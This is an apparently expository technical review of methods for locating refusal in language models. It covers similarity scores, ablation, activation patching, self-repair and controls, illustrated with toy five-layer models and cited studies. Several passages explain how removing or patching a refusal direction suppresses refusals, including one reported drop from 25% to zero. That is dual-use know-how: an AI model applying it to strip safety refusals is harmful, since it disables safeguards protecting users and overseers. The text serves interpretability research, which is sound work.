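$$u_k=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\big(a_k(x)+m_k(x)\big)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\big(a_k(x)+m_k(x)\big)$$

The last token's starting vector is the same for every prompt, so it cancels. The difference-in-means direction, recorded after layer $L$ has added its update, is then

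$$r_L=u_1+u_2+\dots+u_L$$

A similarity profile reflects the size of $r_L$, but which layer computes refusal depends on the individual terms $u_k$ and on how later layers use them.

Consider an imaginary model with five layers. The last token's activation has a shared coordinate that always equals 4, and three others that start at 0:

- Layer 1 writes a moral mark: +0.5 if the request is morally wrong and −0.5 if not. The model uses this mark to answer questions about ethics, but not to decide whether to refuse.
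- Layer 2 works out whether to refuse and writes a verdict: +1 for yes, −1 for no.
- Layer 3 adds nothing at this token.
- Layer 4 multiplies the verdict by four.
- Layer 5 checks only the verdict's sign. It adds 3 to an "opening" coordinate if the verdict is positive and subtracts 3 if it is negative. The model refuses when this coordinate is above zero.

All harmful prompts have the same activation, and so do all harmless ones, so the cosine gap is simply the angle between the two.

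| Layer | Added to the difference (moral, verdict, opening) | Difference so far | Length | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 14° |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 31° |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 31° |
| 4 | (0, 6, 0) | (1, 8, 0) | 8.1 | 90° |
| 5 | (0, 0, 6) | (1, 8, 6) | 10.0 | 103° |

Layer 2 computes whether to refuse. If it wrote nothing, layer 4 would have nothing to multiply, layer 5 would have no sign to check, and the model would never refuse. Removing layer 4 would not change any answer, because layer 5 uses only the sign. Yet similarity drops most at layer 4 and is lowest after layer 5.

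In a second imaginary model, layer 4 computes its own verdict from the request's tokens instead of using the one from layer 2, and adds +3 or −3 accordingly. Every activation at the last token is the same as in the first model, so no similarity score computed from these activations can distinguish the two models. But switching off layer 2 stops all refusals in the first model and none in the second.

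### Onset, slope and peak

Some researchers look in a profile for the layer where the gap begins, others for the layers where it grows fastest, and others, as in *COSMIC*, for the layers where it is largest. In the example, these readings give layers 1, 4 and 5 respectively, and none gives layer 2.

The gap begins at the layer where information related to harm first reaches the measured token. Earlier layers can't have written a difference there, but they may have detected harm at the request's own tokens. The starting layer is misleading if the first information to arrive is something with no role in refusal, such as the moral mark. Matching the prompts can't remove this problem, because a harmful request and a harmless one usually differ in moral content too.

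*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives evidence of such a separation in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's representation of moral content between matched requests. Copying larger parts changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal leveled off once the copied part included a single harm direction. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. The experiment used only 42 matched pairs, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly.

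The gap can also seem to begin too late, because the signal that decides refusal may be small. In the example, if random variation between prompts hid any difference shorter than 5, the gap would seem to begin at layer 4.

Fast growth in the difference at a layer suggests that the layer is doing something, but it may be amplifying an existing signal. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes refusal as involving a "gate", an upstream component that influences whether a later cascade begins, and "amplifiers", later attention heads that strengthen the signal toward refusal. Looking for fast growth would tend to find the amplifiers and could miss the gate.

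Growth also depends on the direction of what a layer adds:

$$\lVert r_L\rVert^2-\lVert r_{L-1}\rVert^2=\lVert u_L\rVert^2+2\,u_L\cdot r_{L-1}$$

Layers 4 and 5 each add a difference of length 6. Layer 4 adds it in nearly the same direction as the existing difference, so the total length grows by 5.8, while layer 5 adds it at right angles, so the total length grows by only 2.0. A layer that reversed the whole difference, with $u_L=-2r_{L-1}$, would leave the length unchanged, even though it might turn every refusal into an answer and every answer into a refusal.

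The peak is a sensible place to put a monitor because the two sets are furthest apart there, but it is the weakest guide to where refusal is computed. By the last layers, the model is computing its next words, which differ between refusing and helping, so much of the difference between the sets may be a consequence of refusal having already been computed.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Suppressing a group of features associated with harmful content had almost no effect on harmful prompts at layer 9. The effects of two groups of features, one for harmful content and one for questions about the model itself, were most distinct at layer 20. At layer 31, suppressing the harm features also changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A large difference in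 representations at layer 31 could therefore partly reflect how the model phrases a refusal.

### Measuring each layer's own contribution

Measuring $u_k$ instead of $r_L$ is an obvious improvement because it removes the differences that a layer only passes on. Layer 3 in the example has a cosine gap of 31° but contributes nothing. Weng and colleagues did this for the attention and feed-forward updates separately.

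The sizes of the contributions are still misleading, since layers 4 and 5 each add 6 while layer 2 adds only 2. A researcher can narrow the measurement to the part that directly affects the output. If $w$ is the direction that makes refusing words more likely, then, leaving aside the final rescaling of the stream, the total push toward those words is a sum over layers:

$$w\cdot r_5=\sum_{k=1}^{5} w\cdot u_k$$

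In the example, $w$ is the opening coordinate, and the measure assigns the whole contribution to layer 5 and none to layer 2, because layer 2's effect is entirely indirect. *How Alignment Routes* uses a measure like this only to screen for components that write to the output, and uses interventions to test which components influence the result. The two imaginary models also have the same contributions at every layer, so this measure can't distinguish them either.

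Later layers may also not use what an earlier layer contributes. In the Sarvam-30B study, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 and tracked the log-probability of refusing words through the later layers. It rose by 1.7 at layer 10, but the gain faded within about two layers. At layer 18, the last layer, the log-probability was −39.7 with the direction and −38.4 without it. Both probabilities are negligible, so next-token probabilities may be a poor way to detect refusal in this model. Adding the same direction while the model generated its answer did produce refusals. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision takes effect over many generated tokens, so a signal that vanishes within one forward pass can still matter.

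Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain recordings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object. Even a component that later stages use could play any of several roles. In the first imaginary model, for example, layers 2 and 5 are both essential, but only layer 2 distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

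### The same function with different representations

The size of a difference is partly arbitrary. Suppose layer 2 wrote a verdict one tenth as large and layer 4 multiplied it by 40 instead of 4. The output would be the same for every prompt, but the cosine gap would grow by less than half a degree at layer 2, where the model computes the verdict.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in a simple case, a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another:

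$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

In a two-layer linear network that computes $W_2W_1x$, the hidden representation is $W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged. The hidden representation becomes $QW_1x$, and its table of pairwise similarities changes unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Braun's team derived the full set of weights that solve a given task and found that the hidden representations can be almost anything. In one solution, they arranged the hidden activations of the training items in the shape of an elephant.

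If a network solves the task while also keeping its weights as small as possible, or keeping its hidden activations and output weights small, the task and the training data fully determine the table of similarities. RSA scores between such networks stayed constant as the researchers moved through the possible weights, whereas scores involving unconstrained networks fluctuated even when both networks computed the same function. Two networks that satisfied different constraints were also imperfectly similar, even though they computed the same function.

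A network's function can also change while its earlier representations stay the same, if only its later weights change. For example, fine-tuning could in principle stop a model from refusing by changing how layer 5 responds to a classification of the request that is still in the residual stream.

These proofs are for two-layer linear networks, but the researchers found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

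Ordinary training would not produce the elephant example. Representations do have to reflect the task when a network must withstand noise in its weights, but not when it must only be accurate on new data or withstand noise in its inputs. Training methods that favor small weights may have a similar effect, which could explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. We don't yet know whether a language model's training constrains its representation of refusal in this way. Until we do, comparing the size of the harm difference at two layers is not a reliable way to compare their importance.

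### Important features with little variance

Trained networks can also devote very different shares of their representations to equally important features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each fact determined one output, and the networks learned both perfectly.

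*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Pushing the activations along a feature's direction changed only the answer for that feature, so the network used both features, and the hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one.

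The order of learning explains part of the imbalance, since training the network on the hard feature first reduced it. Features that were common in the training data also took up more variance than rare ones. The rest of the imbalance seems to arise because a network can represent a complex feature in several non-equivalent ways.

This bias toward easy features can mislead RSA badly. Networks trained on two hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easy features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave similar results. The bias has exceptions. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favored hard features.

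Refusal is plausibly a feature with little variance, since a chat model learns to refuse late in training, after almost everything else about language. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth by variance, while the directions for moral content had ordinary or high variance. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero and left the accuracy of the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. A contrast set in which half the prompts are harmful should increase the refusal direction's share of the variance, but a similarity score that sums over all coordinates could still mostly reflect moral content.

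Intervening on the activations does not fully solve this problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favor high-variance features. Researchers can therefore confirm that a prominent feature matters while missing a less prominent one that matters just as much.

Lampinen's team also gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a mismatch between representation and computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate step is correct but unreadable. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect trained networks to use more readable formats.

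### Stitching networks together

Another way to compare representations is to test whether one can replace the other. In model stitching, a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, then checks whether the combined network still works. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that image networks trained from different starting points could usually be joined this way with little loss of accuracy.

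They then tested whether a working connection requires high CKA. They split one network in the middle and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that at first changed nothing. Next, they trained that layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between successfully stitched networks of the same general type, but accuracy hardly changed. The later layers could evidently use activations that differed substantially from the originals as measured by CKA. The experiment deliberately lowered CKA and used only image networks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces low CKA between interchangeable layers.

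Successful stitching doesn't prove that two networks compute the same thing, either. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, discuss networks that were trained to rely on different visual cues but could still be stitched together. They propose training the connecting layer on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones. The second network may treat such an image very differently from the real one, which reveals a difference between the networks that ordinary stitching misses. Similarly, a layer from one chat model might work inside another even if the first model refuses in response to alarming words and the second in response to the intent of a request.

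### When similarity does track function

Defenders of similarity scores can reply that most of these mismatches come from constructed cases, and that similar representations usually go with similar behavior. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. It is a benchmark that compares 24 similarity measures on language, image and graph networks. In some of its tests, the researchers train ten networks that differ only in random seed, then check whether pairs with more similar representations also behave more similarly.

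Linear CKA ranked first overall for language models. The table gives rank correlations for linear CKA and RSA on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The results for SmolLM2, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters, come from *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026). A positive correlation means that more similar representations went with more similar behavior.

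| Model | Measure | Similar predictions | Similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CKA | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| BERT | RSA | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| SmolLM2 | CKA | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| SmolLM2 | RSA | 0.26 | 0.39 |

These correlations are high enough to make similarity scores useful, but they leave most of the variation in behavior unexplained. Another of the benchmark's tests is closer to the problem of refusal. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data, so that some models learned to rely on them and others did not, and then tested whether each measure could separate the two groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network but only 0.38 for BERT. CKA may therefore fail to distinguish a language model that responds to harmful intent from one that responds to alarming vocabulary.

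Khandait and Gerken got better results by combining several layers into a single comparison. For SmolLM2, one such measure had a correlation of 0.74 with similarity of predictions. It worked best when it combined the deepest layers, but layers spread across the network were better for predicting similarity in accuracy. This fits with each layer adding its output to a running total. The total at the deepest layers includes what earlier layers added, so it can track the model's output closely even if the deepest layers didn't compute most of that output.

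The benchmark compares whole models, so even a perfect correlation would not identify the layer that produces a behavior. Its prediction tests also use only the last layer's representations. The evidence for using similarity scores is strongest when comparing two versions of a chat model, as Zhu and colleagues did, and much weaker when choosing a layer within one model.

Theoretical results also support the reply, but mainly in the direction from similar representations to similar function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if a reader could reconstruct the input equally well from either. It proves that similar representations are equally useful for any task that depends only on the input, but that being equally useful for such a task does not make representations similar. This is compatible with the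 results of Braun's team, because the proof concerns what a reader could extract, and a network's later layers may extract something else. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that similarity limits how much two models' mechanisms can differ, if small changes in a mechanism cause only proportionally small changes in the representations.

Under their definitions and assumptions, both results allow a researcher to infer similar function from high similarity. Neither result supports inferring a difference in function from low similarity, which is the inference a researcher makes when locating refusal in the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are least alike.

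## How ablation and activation patching test a layer's role

We can tell the two imaginary five-layer models apart only by changing something inside them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and controlling language models, describes the general form of such an experiment, in which researchers force one internal quantity to a new value, hold all other causes constant, and compare the output with that of a normal run. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the later layers run as usual on their altered input.

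### Ablating components and changing directions

Ablation can switch off a whole layer, its feed-forward part, or one of its attention heads, which work in parallel. The researcher replaces the component's update with a value that carries no information about the prompt, then measures how far the refusal score $G$ falls on harmful prompts. A large fall shows that the model depends on the component for these prompts, but a component may still be important if the fall is small, because others may have compensated.

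Ablation can replace a component's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers have not agreed on which is best. Setting the output to zero often removes more than the researcher wants to test. If a component adds 10 to some coordinate on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones, zeroing it removes the difference of 1 that the researcher wants to test, along with a constant of 10 that later layers may need. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations are constants of this kind.

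A narrower test removes one direction, such as the difference-in-means direction, from the activations. If refusals become rarer, some later layer uses that direction. But the test doesn't show which layers produced it, because removing a direction from the residual stream at layer 16, for example, removes everything the earlier layers added along it.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the updates of individual attention and feed-forward parts before those updates reached the residual stream. In four models, intervening on 28% to 48% of the earlier parts reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the stream. Intervening on only the parts they had left out had almost no effect in two of the models but a clear effect in Qwen3-4B, so parts outside the selected set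 also mattered in that model. The team claim only that each selected set is sufficient, and a smaller set might also work.

In the reverse test, the researcher adds a direction to the activations for harmless prompts and measures whether $G$ rises. A rise shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the layer where the researcher added it may normally play no part in refusal, like layer 2 in the earlier ten-layer example.

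### Patching from a matched prompt

Activation patching uses a replacement that the model itself produced on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which for refusal could be:

1. Run the model on a prompt that it refuses, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a matched prompt that it answers, and record the output.
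3. Repeat the second run with one activation replaced by the saved one.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation would show where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it handles the landmark. Two harmful prompts, one refused and one answered, test refusal more specifically than a harmful prompt and a matched harmless one.

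Zhang and Nanda normalize the result by the difference between the two unpatched runs. With $G$ as the score, the normalized effect is

$$E=\frac{G_{\text{patched}}-G_{\text{answered}}}{G_{\text{refused}}-G_{\text{answered}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch raises the score all the way to that of the refused prompt. With one refusing opener ("I'm") and one complying opener ("Here"), $G$ is simply the difference between their logits. Here are some invented values:

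| Run | Logit of "I'm" | Logit of "Here" | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I threaten someone with a knife? | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| The second prompt, with one activation from the first | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5. A count of refusals would record this as a complete change, because the patched model now favors a refusal, but would record no change for a patch with an effect of 0.3, which gives a $G$ of −1. A continuous score is therefore better for finding components that each contribute a little.

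### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying activations from a run where the model refuses into one where it answers tests whether those activations are sufficient to produce refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components.

Suppose a model refuses only if one component detects a dangerous topic and another detects a request for instructions. Replacing either signal in a harmful run stops the refusal, so this necessity test finds both components. The sufficiency test, which patches one signal at a time into a harmless run, finds neither, because the other signal is still absent. If either signal were enough by itself, only the sufficiency test would find both, because after one was replaced in a harmful run, the other would still cause refusal.

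The imaginary models show how the tests work together. Let $G$ be the "opening" coordinate, which is 3 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones. Assume that layer 2, and layer 4 in the second model, compute their verdicts from the request's own tokens. The table gives $G$ after three interventions at the last token: setting a layer's update to zero on a harmful prompt, patching that update from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, and patching the whole stream as it leaves the layer.

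| Layer | First model: update zeroed | First: update patched | First: stream patched | Second model: update zeroed | Second: update patched | Second: stream patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All three tests at layer 2 distinguish the models. But in the first model, patching layer 4 is enough to produce refusal even though zeroing it doesn't prevent refusal. Layer 4's update on a harmful prompt is an amplified copy of layer 2's signal, so patching layer 4 also transfers that signal. In the second model, zeroing layer 2 or layer 4 alone changes nothing because layer 5 needs a signal from only one of them. A researcher who ablated one layer at a time would therefore conclude that only layer 5 matters, although zeroing layers 2 and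 4 together would lower $G$ to 0.

Path patching can distinguish some of these cases. The researcher lets the changed activation reach only one later component, while all the others receive the original. This would show that layer 4's update depends on layer 2 in the first model but not in the second.

An activation can be necessary and sufficient for a behavior even if the weights of the patched component did not produce it. *Weight Patching* (2026) raises this objection to activation patching and intervenes on weights instead, to separate the components that implement an ability from those where its results later converge. This comes closer to testing whether a layer's own weights compute refusal.

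### Why patching the stream favors late layers

In the table, patching the stream has a full effect from layer 2 onward in the first model, even at layer 3, which only passes on what layer 2 added. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that any patch in a late layer can restore a behavior without the researcher patching the components that produced it, because the patched activation was computed from unaltered versions of everything before it.

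For the last token, both ends of the curve are fixed in advance. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the last token's vector starts out the same for both prompts, so patching it before the first layer has an effect of exactly 0. After the last layer, that vector fully determines the first token of the answer, so patching it has an effect of exactly 1. Every behavior that shows in the first token therefore gives a curve from 0 to 1, whichever layers are responsible, and only the shape between the two ends is informative.

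A rise between two layers means attention has brought new information to the last token. The feed-forward part cannot cause a rise, because it reads only the vector at its own position. If a researcher patches that vector just before the feed-forward part, it produces the same output as on the refused prompt, so the result is the same as patching just after it. A feed-forward part could therefore turn a recognition of harm into a decision to refuse without causing a rise in this curve. This is a serious limitation, given what Weng and colleagues found about the feed-forward parts.

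The curve shows by which layer the last token has received enough information for the model to refuse. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, patching the stream at the request's tokens gives a second curve. It starts near 1, because replacing all the differing tokens at the first layer amounts to changing the prompt, and it falls to 0 once the last token no longer depends on them. The information moves to the last token in the layers where the first curve rises and the second falls.

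Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, patched the residual stream using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect peaked in late layers in all three models they studied, under each of three training methods. They then examined individual attention heads and feed-forward components and found that some push against refusal, which the residual stream results could not show. However, they used those results to choose the five layers for this more specific test, so they would probably have excluded an early layer that started the refusal process.

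### Redundancy and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a 7-billion-parameter model responds to ablation when it completes factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's update itself contributes to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls after ablation, when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

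Later layers partly compensated for an ablated attention layer. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when attention had raised it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

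$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions count for more. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the rescaling raises all contributions by 2%, the logit gains 0.3. If removing the head also lowers the logit by 0.51, the net loss is 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but they treat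 the figure as a rough indication.

To account for these causes, a researcher can hold the scaling factor at its normal value during the ablation, avoid replacing activations with zeros (which disturbs the size of the residual stream most), report direct and total effects together, and ablate suspected backups jointly. Repair is usually incomplete, so the most important components still tend to stand out, but the ranking of the others is less reliable. Prakash and colleagues found backup features for refusal, so the problem applies there too.

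Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighboring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's update partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would almost never have a cosine similarity as low as −0.1. The reversal was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and it grew or shrank when the researchers changed the strength of the earlier update.

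Ablating layer 10 in such a model therefore also removes most of layer 11's correction of it, so the measured effect is what remains of layer 10's update after that correction. This problem may especially affect refusal studies, because chat templates contain line breaks and the words "user" and "assistant", which were among the tokens with the most corrections in Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Ablating or patching two neighboring layers both separately and together would show whether one mostly undoes the other.

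### Unnatural activations and the choice of score

An intervention can produce a combination of activations that no prompt would produce, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda tested this by disrupting prompts in two ways, either adding random noise to the vectors of the key words or replacing those words with similar ones. They then restored the feed-forward updates of five neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL to see which layers helped the model recover a fact. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replaced words. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

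In a second task, GPT-2 small had to choose between two names in a sentence. The attention heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads showed the same pattern with the names reversed. When the researchers used noise instead, the heads gave the two names almost equal attention, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide these copying heads fully recovered the output after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Evidently, the noise had both removed the information and damaged the mechanism. A matched prompt that the model might receive in practice is therefore a better source of replacement activations than noise.

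Patching several layers at once causes a different distortion. With windows of five layers, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five single-layer effects. The layers may work together, but then the effect can't be attributed to the layer at the window's center. Shen Li's team scaled layers 7 to 12 together, so their result also applies only to the group.

Probabilities are a poor score for these experiments because the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Probabilities can also hide components that work against refusal. In the knife example, the refusing opener has a probability of about 2% on the harmless prompt, so a component that suppresses refusal can lower it by at most about 2 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda missed a head of this kind in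 the name task when they used probability, but found it when they used the difference in logits.

The difference in logits can also mislead, because general damage to the model can look like a specific effect. If a patch damaged the model so badly that every token became equally probable, $G$ in the knife example would rise from −4 to 0, for an effect of 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the answers separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the log-probability of "I'm" would *fall* from about −4 to −11.5, which would reveal the damage.

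### Controls

A capability control tests whether an intervention damages anything besides the target behavior. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluates steering methods on prompts similar to those they are meant to correct and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For refusal, suitable similar prompts would be harmless requests with the same topic and wording as the harmful ones. An intervention that lowers $G$ on harmful prompts but also lowers MMLU scores or makes ordinary answers incoherent is weak evidence about refusal.

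A random-direction control repeats the intervention with a vector of the same length that points in an arbitrary direction. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail, used such controls in five model families. In its Qwen model, intervening along the direction of interest changed 23% of decisions at layer 24 and none at layers 12 and 20. A classifier could predict the decision at layers well before those where the direction had any effect.

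However, a random direction is a weak control. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, ablating a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, whereas ablating the difference-in-means direction may remove far more. A fairer control is a direction between two harmless topics along which activations vary about as much as they do along the difference-in-means direction.

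An experiment on truthfulness shows most clearly why random *locations* are needed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best allowed a classifier to distinguish true from false answers. Adding a simple truthfulness direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well. That would normally count as strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the 16 heads.

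They then trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. The random heads now often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as intervening on every head. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high classifier accuracy. The selected heads' earlier advantage apparently came from the simple intervention, which used the same activation statistics as the selection.

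Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. This is convincing for optimized edits, which can make a component do something it never did before. It applies less directly to patching, which inserts only activations the model computed on another prompt. But patching results still need to be compared across layers, and if a simple steering test favors one layer, the reason may be that the direction or its strength suited that layer better.

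### Locating a behavior and changing it

Researchers often locate a behavior because they want to change or protect it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with changing it. They used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a factual statement, then restores activations to find which ones bring back the right answer. They traced each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, then tried to replace it by editing the weights of one layer at a time.

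The size of a layer's tracing effect did little to predict how well edits to that layer worked. At layer 6, the default for the main editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages partly reflect how well the edits worked. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more, and tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another has added.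 Tracing finds where the information is during a normal run, which need not be where a change would work best.

Later results are more mixed. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons for each fact and produced better edits than methods based on causal tracing, so part of the problem may have been that whole layers are too coarse a unit to edit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that how much it helps to locate a behavior before further training depends on the task. Mechanisms that store knowledge in feed-forward parts tend to stay in place during training, which may explain why studies of removing knowledge report large benefits from locating it first. Mechanisms that rely on attention are more likely to move.

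Researchers also rarely have an independent way to check an answer. *LACUNA* (2026), which provides a testbed for methods that remove knowledge, points out that comparing two localization methods measures only their agreement, and both could be wrong. Likewise, two methods could pick the same layer for refusal and both be wrong.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effects of intervening on a stored fact, including damage to related facts and general abilities. The best predictor was the model's response to a much weaker version of the same intervention. Measures of where the fact was located added little. A developer who wants to protect refusal by freezing layers would likewise learn more from short training runs with different blocks frozen than from a patching curve.

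## Where similarity scores and causal tests agree and disagree

If similarity scores can locate refusal, they should identify roughly the same layers as causal tests, which measure how intervening at each layer affects refusal. Few researchers have run both on the same model with the same prompts, so much of the comparison has to combine studies that used different prompts and interventions.

Some of the causal results come from newer work. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) covers gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model whose feed-forward blocks each contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. In *SoK* (2025), Zhao, Li and Sun removed and altered groups of layers in Llama-2-7B. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides each layer's activations into regions, counts the prompts in regions that contain only harmful or only harmless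 prompts, and intervenes at four layers in each of two models. Two forum posts informally replicate the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Study and prompts | Similarity or separation score | Intervention on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | Shen Li's team, 100 harmful and 100 harmless; Arditi and colleagues, 128 of each | Cosine gap opens and widens over layers 6 to 12 | Removing a direction: the best one comes from layer 12 |
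| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | First informal replication (July 2026), 297 of each | No layer profile | Removing a direction at one layer: strongest at layer 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | Second informal replication, 1,000 matched pairs | Directions from different layers most alike in middle and late layers | Removing one layer's direction: strongest for layers 8 to 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, 200 jailbreak prompts | Harm signal grows fastest around layers 14 to 18 | Removing a harm direction: strong there, weak at layers 4 and 30 |
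| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 32 harmful in the intervention | Clearest separation at layer 17 | Replacing the harm component: weak at layer 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | The same | Clearest separation at layer 18 | Weak at layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | Siu and colleagues, 512 harmful | No layer profile | Removing a direction at one layer: strongest at layer 13 |
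| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on example answers (42) | Nguyen and colleagues, 256 pairs | Direction largest at layers 27 to 31 | Patching the stream: strongest at layers 37 to 41 |
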